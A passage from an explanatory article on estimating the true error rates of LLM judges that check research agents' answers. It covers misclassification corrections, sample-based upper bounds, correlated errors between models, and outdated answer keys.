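true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

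In the example, this is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80, which is the correct 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. That paper defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so its two terms are the reverse of those used here.

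The formula also implies that a checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will report too high a rate of unsupported attributes when fewer than half are unsupported, and too low a rate when more than half are. The reported differences between good and bad agents are therefore smaller than the real ones.

Sensitivity and specificity must be estimated from human-labelled attributes, and small samples leave them quite uncertain. Suppose the two 90% figures came from 100 supported and 100 unsupported attributes. By Lee and colleagues' method, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 16%. With 180 supported and 20 unsupported attributes, it would run from about 4% to 17%. The second interval is narrower because the estimate depends mainly on how often the checker flags supported attributes, which are far more common than unsupported ones.

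A person who checked 200 attributes at random and found 20 unsupported would get an interval of about 7% to 15% for the share that are unsupported, without using a checker. When errors are rare, a checker may therefore be more useful for finding them than for estimating how many there are.

The two approaches can be combined. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method that starts from the rate found by hand and uses the checker to adjust it:

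estimate = rate found by hand + λ × (flag rate on all attributes − flag rate on the hand-checked ones)

λ is the weight that makes the estimate as precise as possible. If people find that 12% of the attributes in their sample are unsupported, and the checker flags 20% of that sample but 18% of all attributes, the sample probably has a slightly higher error rate than the full set. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 12% + 0.5 × (18% − 20%), or 11%.

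The same paper warns that the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The correction divides by their sum minus 1, which is about 0.80 + 0.41 − 1, or 0.21, for SAFE's results on research reports. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate would then change the corrected rate by about five points.

The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from the labelled sample to the full set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers make similar points. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a labelled sample, and the paper applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The assumption is risky if the material varies, as GPT-4's results on AttributedQA and ExpertQA show. Error rates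 measured on founding years, for example, may not hold for descriptions of a company's strategy.

No correction helps when a checker flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true fault rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault and reported a fault rate of 0% for one batch. Only human review can show how many faults the judge missed.

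### What a hand check can establish

A person can estimate an upper limit on the error rate by checking a random sample. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen attributes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a person who finds no errors in such a sample can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Attributes checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate |
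|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too high for very small samples. A user who checks all eight of Vellmark's attributes knows whether that answer is right, but learns little about how the agent will do on the next company. One error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so finding one error in 100 attributes shows only that the error rate is probably below 5%.

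The sample must be random, and each attribute should come from a different row where possible. Errors cluster, so ten attributes of one company provide less information than one attribute from each of ten companies. The rule also assumes that the person notices every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*.

The same rule applies to tests of a checker. Even if Onweller and colleagues had agreed with all 50 to 100 verdicts they reviewed, their judge could still have been wrong 3% to 6% of the time.

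When a checker has already sorted the attributes, it is better to sample the flagged and accepted ones separately. In the 1,000-attribute example, half of the flagged values are unsupported, so a few dozen are enough to show that many flags are false. Only 1.2% of the accepted values are unsupported, so a sample of 50 would probably contain none. In a sample from *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), which has this limitation, an annotator agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 46 of the 51 claims it had labeled unsupported and on all 50 it had labeled supported. Most of the sampled flags were therefore correct, but up to 6% of the accepted claims could still be unsupported.

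A second checker can help decide which claims people should check. In the cardiology study, the doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, but in only 2 of the 89 it did not dispute. Undisputed claims were far more common, so they probably still contained most of the missed errors.

### Mistakes that the agent and the checker share

Agreement between models is limited evidence that an answer is correct, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. When a model graded others against its own answers, it overrated those less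 accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in more recent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

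Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models were much less accurate. In these tests, the models had to pick the response people preferred, so the correlation could be higher or lower when a model checks a claim against a page.

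For a lookup, a shared source may matter more than a shared model, since two unrelated models will both accept Leeds if they read only the outdated directory page. A checker that started from the company register would be more independent.

People can share a checker's mistakes too. In Huang and colleagues' study, when a specialist and an agent had both misjudged a claim, the specialist never changed to the right answer after seeing the agent's verdict.

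### Wrong answer keys and changed pages

A checker can also be marked wrong when it is right, because the answer key contains errors. *FineVerify* (2026) found errors in 10 of 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, even though students had spent a long time checking the benchmark's evidence. In some, the question, answer or evidence was inconsistent, and others had more than one valid answer. Two of the paper's authors reviewed only the questions that their system had flagged, so the true error rate is probably at least 5%.

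At that rate, a perfect agent would score about 95%, and small differences between agents near that level would mean little. Errors in the key affect whole-answer scores most, as judging errors do. If 1% of the key's cells were wrong, independently of one another, a correct answer would fail on about 8% of eight-cell lookups.

Answer keys also go out of date. *CMASS* (2026), a set of tests for search agents, excluded an undated question because its stored answer was out of date. *Ko-WideSearch* puts an "as-of" date on tables whose values change, but someone still has to recheck them periodically.

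Cited pages also change, and a checker usually opens them later than the agent did. If the directory corrected Vellmark's address to York after the agent had read it, a checker would find no support for Leeds and might mark it as invented. If the company later added its headcount to its home page, a citation of that page for the headcount would pass even though it was wrong when the agent wrote it. A copy of the page saved when the agent read it prevents both mistakes, but the checker also has to open the current page to find out whether the value is still true.
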